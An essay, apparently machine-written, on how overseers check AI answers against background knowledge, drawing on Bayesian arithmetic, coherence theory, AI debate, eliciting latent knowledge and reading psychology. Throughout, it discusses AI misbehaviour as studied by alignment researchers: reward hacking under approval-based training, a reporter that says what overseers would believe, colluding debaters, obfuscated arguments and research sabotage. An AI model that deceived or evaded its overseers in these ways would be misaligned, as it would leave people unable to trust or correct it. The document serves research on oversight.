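# Consistency with background knowledge as a check on AI claims and reasoning

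## What it means to check an AI's claim against what is already known

Checking an AI's answer against background knowledge means judging how well it fits what one already has reason to believe, without verifying the answer itself. People do this all the time, mostly without noticing. AI developers also depend on it whenever they ask people or other models to rate answers that the raters could not have produced. The check can accept a false answer or reject a true one, and both errors matter more as AI systems take on work that few people can verify.

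In an invented case, a reader who has spent years studying medieval farming records asks an AI system about the history of lighthouses. The answer reads well and cites Ruth Ellery's *Keepers of the Northern Shore* (1994) for one of its claims. The reader knows Ellery's work on manor courts, grain prices and quarrels between tenants, and as far as the reader knows, she never published anything about the sea. The reader therefore doubts that the book exists before looking anything up.

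The reader of an AI's output is its overseer, the person or model that must decide whether to accept it. The overseer has reason to be suspicious, because language models fabricate content often enough that the problem has a name, hallucination. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines hallucination as inaccurate or fabricated content presented as fact.

### Three comparisons

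The reader doubted the claim after comparing it with what they already knew about Ellery's career. This check took a second, and it is only as reliable as the reader's memory.

The reader could also compare the claim with other things the AI has said, for example by asking when the first edition came out and who published it. If one reply gives 1994 and another gives 1998, at least one of them is false, and someone who had never heard of Ellery could see that. Deliberately questioning the source of a claim to expose contradictions is called cross-examination. This check doesn't show which of two contradictory statements is wrong, and a model that gives the same invented year every time will pass it.

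The reader could also look for the reference in a library catalogue, which the AI had no part in making. How much this check shows depends on what the catalogue covers, since it may not list a pamphlet from a village press. It also depends on whether the record is independent, since a web page that copied the reference from another chatbot's answer provides no further evidence that the work exists.

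People say "it doesn't check out" in all of these cases. Background knowledge is whatever the overseer already knows or can look up independently of the output being judged, so it includes both the memory and the catalogue. It excludes the AI's other statements, because they come from the source being checked. Prior belief is a looser notion that covers whatever someone thinks about a matter before seeing the AI's answer, and much of it is usually false.

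### Direct inspection, and where it gives out

Direct inspection means checking an output by its own content, for example by re-deriving a proof, running code or adding up figures. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reproduces a small model's solution to a school problem about three children's drawings. The solution correctly works out that the children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gives the total as 31. A reader can find the correct total, 41, without knowing anything about the model or the children. A larger model acting as overseer still accepted the solution.

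A reader who wants to know whether the book cited as "Ellery, 1994" exists has to look outside the AI's answer, because the citation alone can't show it. The same is true of most claims about the world, which can only be checked by comparing them with something else.

In other cases, the overseer can see the whole answer but still cannot judge it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes tasks that a person can do, tasks that a person cannot do but can judge from the result (such as a robot's backflip), and tasks where a person cannot judge the result even after seeing it. A move by AlphaZero, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level, falls in the third category, because only a player of roughly its strength could assess the move by looking at it.

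Inspecting an AI's output is more often impractical than impossible. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research plan from Google DeepMind, imagine an AI that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers could verify one, but it would take them so long that obtaining even a single verified example for training would be impractical. Mitchell and colleagues point out that long-form text also often has no single correct answer to check against. When an algorithm can verify the result, Shah and colleagues note, developers can train on the algorithm's results and don't need a more sophisticated form of oversight.

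### Fitting and being true

A set of statements is consistent if all of them can be true together. By that definition, the lighthouse book is consistent with everything the reader knows, because Ellery could have written about both manor courts and lighthouses. To find a contradiction, the reader would have to know something much stronger, such as that Ellery never published outside medieval history, and hardly anyone could be sure of that. The reader is instead judging plausibility, which is how likely a claim seems to an overseer, given that overseer's background knowledge.

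If a claim contradicts background knowledge, then the claim or some of that supposed knowledge must be false. People often say "inconsistent with what we know" when they only mean "implausible". Implausibility is a matter of degree, and how much it should lower one's confidence is a question for probability theory.

Suppose the book turns out to exist. Ellery's grandfather kept a lighthouse, and after she retired she wrote a short history of it for a local press. The reader's doubt was then a false alarm, which is when a check flags a true claim. Suppose instead that the AI cites Ellery, *Tenants and Their Courts*, 1994, a book that does not exist. The subject is hers, the decade is right, and the title sounds like her other titles, so the reader accepts the citation. This is a miss, which is when a check passes a false claim, and it happened even though everything the reader believed about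 Ellery was correct.

False alarms are easier to notice than misses. People look up a claim they have flagged, so they tend to find out if it was true, but they have no reason to look up a false claim that fits what they already know. Measuring misses therefore requires an experiment with ground truth, meaning a correct answer that the experimenters know and use to score people's judgments.

The problem is worse when the overseer's beliefs are wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) built the test questions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* around this problem. One of their topics is supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks that no such aircraft ever existed will be inclined to believe that American policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research, which is false but fits their belief, and to disbelieve that it restricted an existing market,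 which is true.

### Who the overseer is

The person checking a claim is often an ordinary user. Chat products carry notices telling people to "double-check" what they read, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that users have virtually no means of doing so. They also cite studies in which users took fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A user who had never heard of Ellery might find the lighthouse reference reassuring for that reason.

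Experts have more background knowledge, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that they also often find AI solutions hard to verify. The paper also points out that most studies measure whether the overseer reached the right verdict, and few measure whether the overseer found the actual error. Someone who rejects the lighthouse citation because "Ellery only does farming" is right if the book is invented, but would have rejected a genuine one for the same reason.

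The overseer may also be a paid rater or another model, whose verdicts also help train the model being checked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. When an AI supplies the verdicts instead of people, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Either way, the overseer's approval becomes the reward. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training produces models that merely sound truthful. Shah and colleagues suggest that raters may also favour responses that match their own beliefs and worldview, which would teach a model to tell people what they already think.

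Wang measured the drift by training small language models on school mathematics, using as the reward another model's opinion of whether each solution was correct. This overseer model saw the problem and the solution but had no answer key, so in Wang's view it was scoring plausibility rather than correctness. In one pairing of models, the overseer accepted 27 percent of wrong answers at the start of training and 86 percent late in training, while the trained model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33 to 25 percent. A stronger overseer accepted 16 percent of wrong answers at first and 47 percent later, while the trained model's accuracy stayed at 33 percent.

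The trained models were tiny. The smallest did not detectably improve even when Wang rewarded correct answers directly, so its lack of progress is not evidence against the overseers. The next larger model gained about five percentage points from direct rewards but nothing detectable from an overseer's approval.

The pattern also appears with much larger models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the only overseer. During training, the reward rose while accuracy fell, and the overseer's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were right. They used mathematics because it let them measure the drop in accuracy. The tasks that worry them, such as open-ended research or summaries of very long documents, have no answer key, so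 a developer who saw the reward rise would think the model was improving.

Training reinforces whatever the overseer passes, so one cannot measure an overseer's miss rate once and rely on it afterwards. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that these may not look like the mistakes people make. Mitchell and colleagues expect, but did not measure, a similar loop in deployed products, where a tired user's quick approval can become training data.

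### Informed oversight

The reader of the lighthouse answer lacks what Shah and colleagues call informed oversight, in which the overseer knows everything that the AI "knew" when it produced an output and always correctly endorses the outputs. They argue that meeting both conditions would rule out misalignment, by which they mean an AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They use "knew" broadly, to include rules of thumb that the system learned in training but could not put into words, much as a person's unconscious biases are among the reasons for what that person does.

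An informed overseer would know if the AI had produced the title in the Ellery citation from a habit of joining likely words to a likely name, and so would not need to check it against Ellery's career. It is unclear how an overseer could come to know this. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *informed oversight* considers letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes along with its action, but objects that the overseer would then have to understand how the agent's mind works. Even an overseer who knew everything the AI knows would miss the AI's honest mistakes. An overseer with none of this access is left with checking claims against background knowledge.

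### Debate and consultancy

Two procedures are meant to give such an overseer more information. In debate, proposed by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements for their own side and against the other. A human or model judge reads the exchange and decides who wins, and each system tries only to win. The hope that this will help the overseer rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", where a lie is a statement that the model making it believes is false. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

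Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At each step the judge may feel sure, based on what comes to mind, and then a fact the judge had forgotten or never knew overturns the verdict. The debate should therefore continue until one side believes that nothing more it could add would change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure.

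Debate can also serve as a training method. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic that argued against each solution, the trained model's best accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 percent and, more usefully, stayed near its peak as training continued. They had to cap the length of the critiques because the judge favored long ones, and without a cap the critic won almost every time. Recchia and colleagues worry that a system may have good reasons for an answer but be unable to explain them, and that debate would then reward it for switching to an answer that is easier to defend.

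Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as the comparison procedure. A single expert argues for one of two answers, which the experimenters assign at random, so the expert defends the wrong one half the time. The judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a rater also faces one source that knows more than the rater and may not be honest.

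How much the judge already knows greatly affects what such an experiment measures. Michael and colleagues took their questions from science fiction stories that the judges had not read, so that background knowledge would not help. The judge's opening estimate was between 45 and 55 percent in 91 percent of debates. Carro and colleagues instead asked about real technology and recorded what each judge believed beforehand. About half the judges started with a true general belief and half with a false one.

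## When agreement with prior knowledge is evidence of truth

The reader who doubted Ellery's lighthouse book faced a question of probability: if a citation looks wrong, how likely is it to be wrong? Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a degree of belief, gives the answer to anyone who has three numbers. They are how often the AI's claims are false, how often the check flags the false ones, and how often it flags the true ones. In symbols, with the bar meaning "given that":

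P(false | flagged) = P(flagged | false) × P(false) ÷ P(flagged)

### Bayes' rule with numbers

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 claims, 200 of them false, and the overseer's check flags 70 percent of the false claims and 10 percent of the true ones. The check then flags 140 false claims and 80 true ones, so a flagged claim is false with probability 140/220, or 64 percent. It passes 60 false claims and 720 true ones, so a claim that passes is false with probability 60/780, or 7.7 percent. Before the check, the overseer could only assign every claim the same 20 percent probability of being false.

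How much the overseer learns from a pass or a flag depends on how differently the check treats false and true claims. Here the odds that a claim is false start at 1 to 4. A flag multiplies those odds by seven, because the check flags false claims seven times as often as true ones. A pass divides them by three, because the check passes true claims three times as often as false ones. If the check flagged both kinds equally often, neither result would change the odds.

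Now suppose training has selected the AI's answers for plausibility, so that the check flags only 15 percent of its false claims. A claim that passes is then false with probability 170/890, or 19.1 percent. The overseer started at 20 percent, so it has learned almost nothing. The 15 percent is invented, but in one of Wang's training runs the overseer model ended up accepting 86 percent of wrong answers, close to the 85 percent assumed here.

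The check also weakens if the AI knows much more than the overseer, because many of its true claims will look wrong to the overseer. If the check still flags 70 percent of false claims but now flags 40 percent of true ones, the probability that a flagged claim is false drops from 64 percent to 30 percent (140/460). A better-informed AI would presumably make fewer false claims too. If only 5 percent of its claims were false, that probability would drop to about 8 percent.

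| The AI's claims | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Chance that a passed claim is false | Chance that a flagged claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 70% | 10% | 7.7% | 64% |
| Selected for plausibility | 15% | 10% | 19.1% | 27% |
| Beyond the overseer's knowledge | 70% | 40% | 11% | 30% |
| Both | 15% | 40% | 26% | 9% |

The bottom row is the worrying case, in which the AI knows more than its overseer and its errors all sound right. A claim flagged for looking wrong is then more likely to be true than a claim picked at random, so an overseer who rejected flagged claims would do worse than one who ignored the check.

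### One claim from one source

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, give a formula for a single report. Let c be the probability of the claim given the hearer's background knowledge, before anyone reports it. Let r be the reliability of the source. To get r, divide the chance that the source makes the claim when it is false by the chance that it makes the claim when it is true, and subtract the result from 1. The hearer's confidence after the report should be

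1 ÷ ((1 − r)/c + r).

In one example, a stranger at a party mentions large colonies of wild boar in southern Greenland. If the claim had a 5 percent chance of being true beforehand and the stranger's reliability is 0.9, the hearer should end up 34 percent confident in it. A zoologist with a reliability of 0.99 should bring the hearer to 84 percent. For any fixed reliability short of 1, the more probable the claim was beforehand, the higher the final confidence, so in this sense fitting what one already knows always counts in a claim's favour.

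The proof holds reliability r fixed, but training on an overseer's approval makes an AI more likely to assert a falsehood if it sounds right, so r falls for exactly the claims where c is high. An implausible claim from the same AI may deserve more trust than usual, since the training offers little reward for making one up.

### Witnesses who agree

People also believe a story because several witnesses tell it. The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic account in 1946, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes. Even though each witness may be fairly unreliable and the story may be unlikely, if they tell it independently, "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely", because a false witness could have told any of a vast number of stories. Lewis compared a chance agreement to repeatedly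 drawing the one white marble from a huge lot.

Suppose a story has a 10 percent chance of being true, and each witness is twice as likely to tell it if it is true as if it is false. One witness raises the probability to 18 percent, and five independent witnesses raise it to 78 percent. If each witness were equally likely to tell the story either way, any number of independent witnesses would leave it at 10 percent. The philosopher Laurence BonJour held that enough agreement could establish a story even if no witness had any credibility alone. In 2002 Erik Olsson proved that this cannot happen if the witnesses are independent in the standard sense, meaning that, given whether the story is true or false, one witness's report does not change the probability of another's.

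It seems natural to go further and say that the better a set of reports hangs together, the likelier it is to be true. Philosophers call this property coherence, and have proposed many ways to measure it. Bovens and Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure can make the more coherent set always the more probable one, even with independent and equally reliable witnesses. Their later paper shows why with two pairs of claims:

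- In pair A, both claims are true with probability 20 percent, exactly one is false with probability 70 percent, and both are false with probability 10 percent.
- In pair B, the corresponding figures are 10, 10 and 80 percent, so the claims mostly stand or fall together.

If the witnesses have a reliability of 0.9, their reports make pair B more probable than pair A, at 85 percent versus 74 percent. At a reliability of 0.5, pair A is more probable, at 35 percent versus 29 percent. A measure of coherence depends only on the claims, so it must rank the pairs the same way in both situations and will be wrong in one of them.

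Bovens and Hartmann accept the objection that pair A was likelier to begin with, and the idea holds for pairs that start out equally likely, but it fails for sets of three claims. They give two such sets that each start at 5 percent, and the order still flips. The first set is likelier when reliability is high (65 percent against 61), and the second is likelier when it is low (17 percent against 15). These gaps are small, but the proof needs only one reversal.

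Olsson reached a similar result in 2005 with a different argument, about two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. Michael Huemer (2006), reviewing Olsson's *Against Coherence*, questioned several of its assumptions. For example, one proposed measure does track truth if one also holds fixed how likely each claim was by itself, which Olsson does not allow. Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia entry, last revised in 2025, also reports computer simulations in which the more coherent set was usually the more probable, for almost all the established measures. So coherence is still useful as a rule of thumb, but how far to trust it depends on how reliable the sources are, which coherence cannot establish.

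An AI can also make an answer more coherent by adding to it. In the encyclopedia's example, the reports that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety cannot fly fit together badly, but they fit well once we add that Tweety is a penguin. Leaving aside who reported what, the three claims are never more likely to be true together than the first two are. If a third witness independently says that Tweety is a penguin, that testimony can more than make up the difference. But if the source of the first two claims adds the third when someone points out the problem, the addition isn't independent testimony.

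### Whether one model can be several witnesses

An overseer can ask a model the same question twenty times and see if the answers agree, but by the standard definition the answers are not independent. If a model once invents 1994 as the year of Ellery's book, the same training makes it more likely to give 1994 again. Bovens and Hartmann point out that sources acting in unison are indistinguishable from a single source, and Huemer notes that one witness adds little support to an improbable story by repeating it. Within one conversation the dependence is stronger, because the model's earlier answers are part of the text it uses to produce the next one. Olsson raises a similar problem for human memory, where "remembering" one thing makes a person more likely to "remember" others that fit it.

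Lewis's marble example also assumes that a false witness picks from a great many equally likely stories. A language model's errors, however, cluster around certain answers. If a model gives the wrong date for a book on manor courts, it will tend to be a date that such books often have, and another model trained on similar text may well give the same one.

Agreement can still count as evidence when reports are not independent. Huemer's condition is that, given one report, a second matching report must be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For an AI, this means its true answers must repeat more reliably than its false ones. Suppose that, of the 200 false claims in the earlier example, the model repeats 120 every time it is asked and varies its answer on the other 80, while 760 of the 800 true claims are stable. An overseer who keeps only the stable answers cuts the share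 of falsehoods from 20 percent to 120/880, or 13.6 percent. This is a useful reduction, but asking a hundred times will not lower the share further, whereas a hundred independent and somewhat reliable witnesses would have brought it close to zero.

Two AI systems are not necessarily independent either. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because the debaters could then collude on lies that sound consistent. They made debate a contest so that each debater gains by exposing the other's lies.

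### Why a lie should be harder to keep up

The case for that contest rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, suggest that consistency tests could one day detect lies, on the related assumption that consistent answers are easier to give when telling the truth. Neither paper sets out the reasoning as a chain of premises, but it goes roughly like this:

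1. All truths are consistent with one another, so a source that states only truths never contradicts itself or the facts.
2. A false claim conflicts with some of the facts, and explaining away one conflict takes further false claims, which bring conflicts of their own.
3. The overseer, or an opposing AI, can find one of these conflicts and the overseer can recognise it.
4. Making up a story that avoids every conflict takes more work than reporting what one knows.
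5. Training pushes a system towards whatever wins approval for less work.

True statements are consistent with each other, but even an honest source will contradict itself if some of its beliefs are mistaken, because it can only report what it believes. In an example from Fluri and colleagues, a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. To be consistent, it must also give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong, but the overseer has no reason yet to suspect a lie.

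Irving and colleagues use a game to show how one lie leads to others. Two players can see a photograph and a judge cannot. One player truthfully says that it shows a cat, and marks a small rectangle centred on the cat's green eye. The other, who has to argue for a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. The first player replies that if it were grass, there should be more green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The argument narrows to a single pixel, which the honest player can reveal to the judge. When Irving and colleagues played the game informally, they found it extremely difficult to lie.

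A photograph favours the honest player because each pixel must be consistent with its neighbours. The invented title *Tenants and Their Courts* is connected to almost nothing that a reader could check without a catalogue. A lie is therefore harder to sustain the more closely its subject is connected to things the overseer can check.

Another of their examples, counting the prime numbers up to some limit, shows how an opponent might find the conflict. Suppose an AI gives a false count for the numbers up to about a billion. Its opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them is false too. The opponent picks a false one, asks for counts of its two halves, and repeats the process. After about thirty steps the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge can easily check whether it is prime. Apart from that check, the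 judge has only done some addition. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect players, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time.

The proof assumes ideal players and an ideal judge. The opponent has to know which half contains the false count, and the judge has to accept the reasoning. Irving and colleagues worry about cases where an AI opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, because the opponent's reply may depend on premises that both AIs know to be true but the judge rejects. Later experiments with judges who hold prior beliefs are directly relevant to this worry.

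There is some evidence that liars do worse when they have to stick to one story. In the main experiment in the 2018 paper, two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4 percent of the time. The honest player won 88.9 percent of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4 percent when the liar could win by getting the judge to settle on any wrong digit.

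Even so, neither player could fake a pixel, a guarantee that an overseer of a language model doesn't have. The successful lies mostly involved the digits 8 and 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. This is probably because the rules let players reveal only inked pixels, so the honest player could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

In *Debate update*, a report on debates between people, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe another way to keep a debater's answers consistent. Whenever a debater made a statement, the researchers saved a "copy" of that debater, which the opponent could question later. The copy did not know which part of the argument was now in dispute, so it could not tailor its answers.

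Concluding that a trained system will be honest because lying takes more work requires further premises. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI research agent that might sabotage its company's work by producing false results. To conclude that debate training makes the agent safe, they need four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate implies being mostly honest, the agent stays about as honest once in use, and its work can tolerate some errors. The argument that lying takes more work supports only the second claim.

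### A model that reports what the overseer would believe

A system could avoid the work of inventing a cover story by taking one from the overseer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this possibility with an AI that controls a vault containing a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan. People approve plans whose forecast footage looks good. Some of those plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, even though nobody watching the footage could see it.

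The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope it will still answer truthfully in harder ones. Two different kinds of reporter would get perfect marks on the simple cases. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the plan, and gives that answer. The two agree whenever people judge correctly, but if people misjudge some of the training cases, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes.

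The human simulator is close to the worst possible source for an overseer who checks answers against background knowledge. Because it says the diamond is safe whenever the overseer would think so, its answers always pass the check and should not change the overseer's confidence. The simulator also weakens the premise that a false story takes more work than a true one, since it can draw the whole story from a person's ordinary beliefs about rooms and cameras.

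An overseer could respond by comparing answers across cases. Given two nearly identical plans, one with obvious tampering and one with tampering that no person could see, a human simulator reports tampering only in the obvious case, and someone who compares the answers may notice the discrepancy. Christiano and colleagues discuss training a reporter with a penalty for such inconsistencies, but reply that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent on any test people can apply. They suspect this is always possible, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, and many incompatible stories are consistent. They also argue that the effort needed to fake consistency depends mainly on how complicated the human picture of the world is, so as the predictor grows, translating it honestly may become harder than faking consistency. They call this argument "very far from watertight",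 and leave open that some consistency check would make honesty much easier than faking.

Another idea is to check whether the reporter contains a simulation of a human. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which summarises a contest for solutions, describes proposals to test whether a second model can predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity. This should be easy if the reporter is a human simulator, because it must then contain something like a model of a person. The approach assumes that an honest reporter would contain much less of this, which is not obvious, because an honest reporter also has to know what people mean by their questions.

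The simplest test is to look in the vault. A human simulator tailors its answers to the evidence it expects people to have, so evidence it did not expect can expose it. In one of the report's examples, a thief leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen tears much later. Christiano and colleagues favour independent sensors but do not want to depend on them, because a capable enough planner might find a way around each new one, and people would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from their own AI.

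The vault is a thought experiment, and Christiano and colleagues count a training strategy as a failure if it fails in any possible case, so they don't estimate how often real training would produce a human simulator. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, since translating what the predictor has already computed may be the most natural way to answer. They claim that doing well on questions people can answer doesn't guarantee honest answers to the hard ones.

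### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, the honest side always knew which half to attack. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often prevent this by making what they call an obfuscated argument, which has a great many steps, nearly all of them sound, and a false conclusion. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the argument goes wrong.

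Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is the question of whether RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes, has any prime factors. The dishonest side picks a number X and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it, so there is none. The honest side knows that one of these two claims must be false. But to keep identifying the false one as the range narrows, it would have to factor the number, and RSA encryption relies on that being infeasible. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and that the honest side's proof is easy to check. They had more trouble with their debaters' physics questions, which were about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a debater could build obfuscated arguments for all of these that looked just like honest ones.

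A debater can defend a false answer by choosing a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues for the claim, argues that it supports the answer, and then repeats the process with the claim in place of the answer. After enough rounds, the debater has collected a number of substantial false claims, without needing to know which ones are false, and almost anything follows from them.

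Honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano drew diagrams of honest answers to two of the physics questions, and each already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in. To decide for the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. In both kinds of debate, the judge sees one side say that the long argument is very probably sound and the other say that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding the false one, so by Bayes' rule, finding 20 sound steps is almost no evidence that the argument is good.

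The overseer can still trust some long arguments. Barnes and Christiano conclude that random checking works for arguments small enough to search, and for those that can be wrong only if they contain many flaws. But they think many important decisions rest on neither kind. An expert may be justifiably 90 percent sure of something because of long experience, yet be unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

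### Replies to obfuscation

Part of the problem is that, in the original theory, the honest side might need an exponential number of steps to follow a computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly with the size of the problem. The honest side can win these debates even against an opponent that uses exponentially many steps. But this helps only if someone can write the computation out in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this form can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own route to the answer is short. The AI then has to break its short route into simpler pieces, which makes obfuscation possible again.

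*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduces prover-estimator debate, which changes the opponent's task. The prover, the AI that makes the argument, breaks it into steps as before. The opponent, called the estimator, gives a probability for each step instead of having to name the false one. The prover must then challenge one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step.

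Suppose an obfuscated argument has 100 steps, all of them needed, and exactly one is false. The estimator gives each step a 99 percent chance of being true. The prover can't gain by disputing any one of these estimates, because it can't identify the false step either. But if the steps were independent, the chance that all 100 were true would be only 37 percent, so the estimator has removed most of the conclusion's support without finding the flaw.

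This works even if the estimates are incorrect, as long as the prover has no efficient way to tell them from the truth, a condition called computational indistinguishability. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the estimator's error is at most 1/q², where q is the number of steps. In this example, that is at most one part in ten thousand.

The protocol's guarantee for true claims also assumes stability, which means that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the steps. A prover might know that a conclusion is right and have an argument for it with 100 true steps, but be unable to show that any given step is more than 99 percent likely. An estimator can then give the same probabilities as before, so the true conclusion also ends up at 37 percent. An overseer that avoids accepting the obfuscated falsehood therefore also rejects the true conclusion,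 unless the prover can find a shorter or more robust argument for it.

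## How readers compare claims with what they know

At some point in checking an AI's answer, a person usually reads a claim and judges whether it is believable. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgment for more than thirty years, mostly with sentences much simpler than the claims an overseer has to judge. They disagree about whether readers check a claim as they read it, but they have found several conditions under which people accept things they know to be false.

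### Believing first or checking first

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued in 1991 that people cannot understand a sentence without first accepting it. In his account, doubt comes afterwards and takes effort, so a tired or distracted reader may never question the claim. Gilbert took this idea from Spinoza and contrasted it with Descartes's view that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it.

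In one of Gilbert's experiments, people learned supposed words of Hopi, a Native American language, from sentences such as "A Monishna is a star". After each sentence, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. On some trials, a tone sounded at that moment and participants had to press a key. Later they tended to misremember false sentences from the interrupted trials as true, but not true ones as false. If people stayed neutral until they had made a judgment, the interruption should have caused both mistakes. In a later experiment, people read crime reports in which the colour of the text marked some details as false. When readers were rushed or distracted, the false details swayed the prison terms they recommended.

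But the participants in these experiments had no knowledge to check the sentences against. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, raise this objection and argue that people with relevant knowledge use it while they read. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, add that readers can infer nothing from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so they have little reason to care.

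Richter and colleagues repeated the experiment with real facts. Their 36 psychology students had firm beliefs about some of the sentences ("Soft soap is edible") and only weak ones about others ("Toothpaste contains sulfur"). When their beliefs were weak, distraction lowered their later accuracy on false sentences from 55 to 45 percent, much as Gilbert would predict. When their beliefs were firm, accuracy fell from 83 to 79 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. In a second experiment, 38 students saw only sentences about which people have firm beliefs, without the labels "true" and "false". Distraction made no difference to their accuracy, and neither did telling them to memorise the sentences instead of judging them.

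Gilbert's account may still be right for readers who know little about a subject. Richter and colleagues make this point, using the example of lay people reading medical information. Many people who consult an AI also know little about the subject they are asking about.

### The epistemic Stroop task

Better memory for falsehoods is only indirect evidence that people check sentences as they read. For a more direct test, Richter and colleagues adapted the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. People slow down if the word names a different colour, because they read it even though they are supposed to ignore it.

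In the new version, 32 students watched three-word German sentences appear on a screen, one word every 750 milliseconds. A tone sounded at one of the words, and the student pressed a key to say whether that word was spelled correctly. The task never required them to consider whether a sentence was true. In the trials that mattered, the tone came at the last word, which completed an obviously true or false sentence. Half of these last words were misspelled. In some of the other trials the tone came at the first or second word, so students could not just wait for the third.

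When the last word was spelled correctly, students took 744 milliseconds on average to answer "yes" after a true sentence and 893 after a false one. If they had paid attention only to the spelling, the two times should have been about the same. False sentences delayed "no" answers by only 46 milliseconds, compared with 149 for "yes", so surprise that slows every response equally would not explain the full delay. Richter and colleagues conclude that the students had already begun to reject the false sentence, and that this "no" interfered with the "yes" the spelling required. The words in the true and false sentences were associated about equally closely in ordinary text, so familiar word pairs do not explain the difference.

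Another experiment, with 37 students and faster presentation, found the same effect. It also found that students were slower to say "no" than "yes" after true sentences. Readers seem to accept true statements and reject false ones automatically.

The check works only when the reader's knowledge is accessible, certain and relevant. Knowledge is accessible if the sentence brings it to mind without a deliberate search, and relevant if it bears on whether the sentence is true. Most people can reject "Fire trucks are green" at once because they picture a red one. They can also tell that "Apple trees bloom in December" is probably false, but many could not say when the trees do bloom. Richter and colleagues warn that when the knowledge is less salient, people can fail to reject even information they know to be false.

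### Beliefs in place of facts

The sentences about soap and fire trucks concern facts that nobody disputes. On contested subjects, a reader may have a firm opinion but know little about the facts. Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, tested what happens when opinion and fact conflict. They wrote four claims on each of 14 issues, including cannabis, vegan diets for children and fuel from plants, with one true and one false claim for each side. For example, someone who thinks biomass is a green alternative to oil would welcome the false claim that German biomass could already meet the country's whole demand for fuel.

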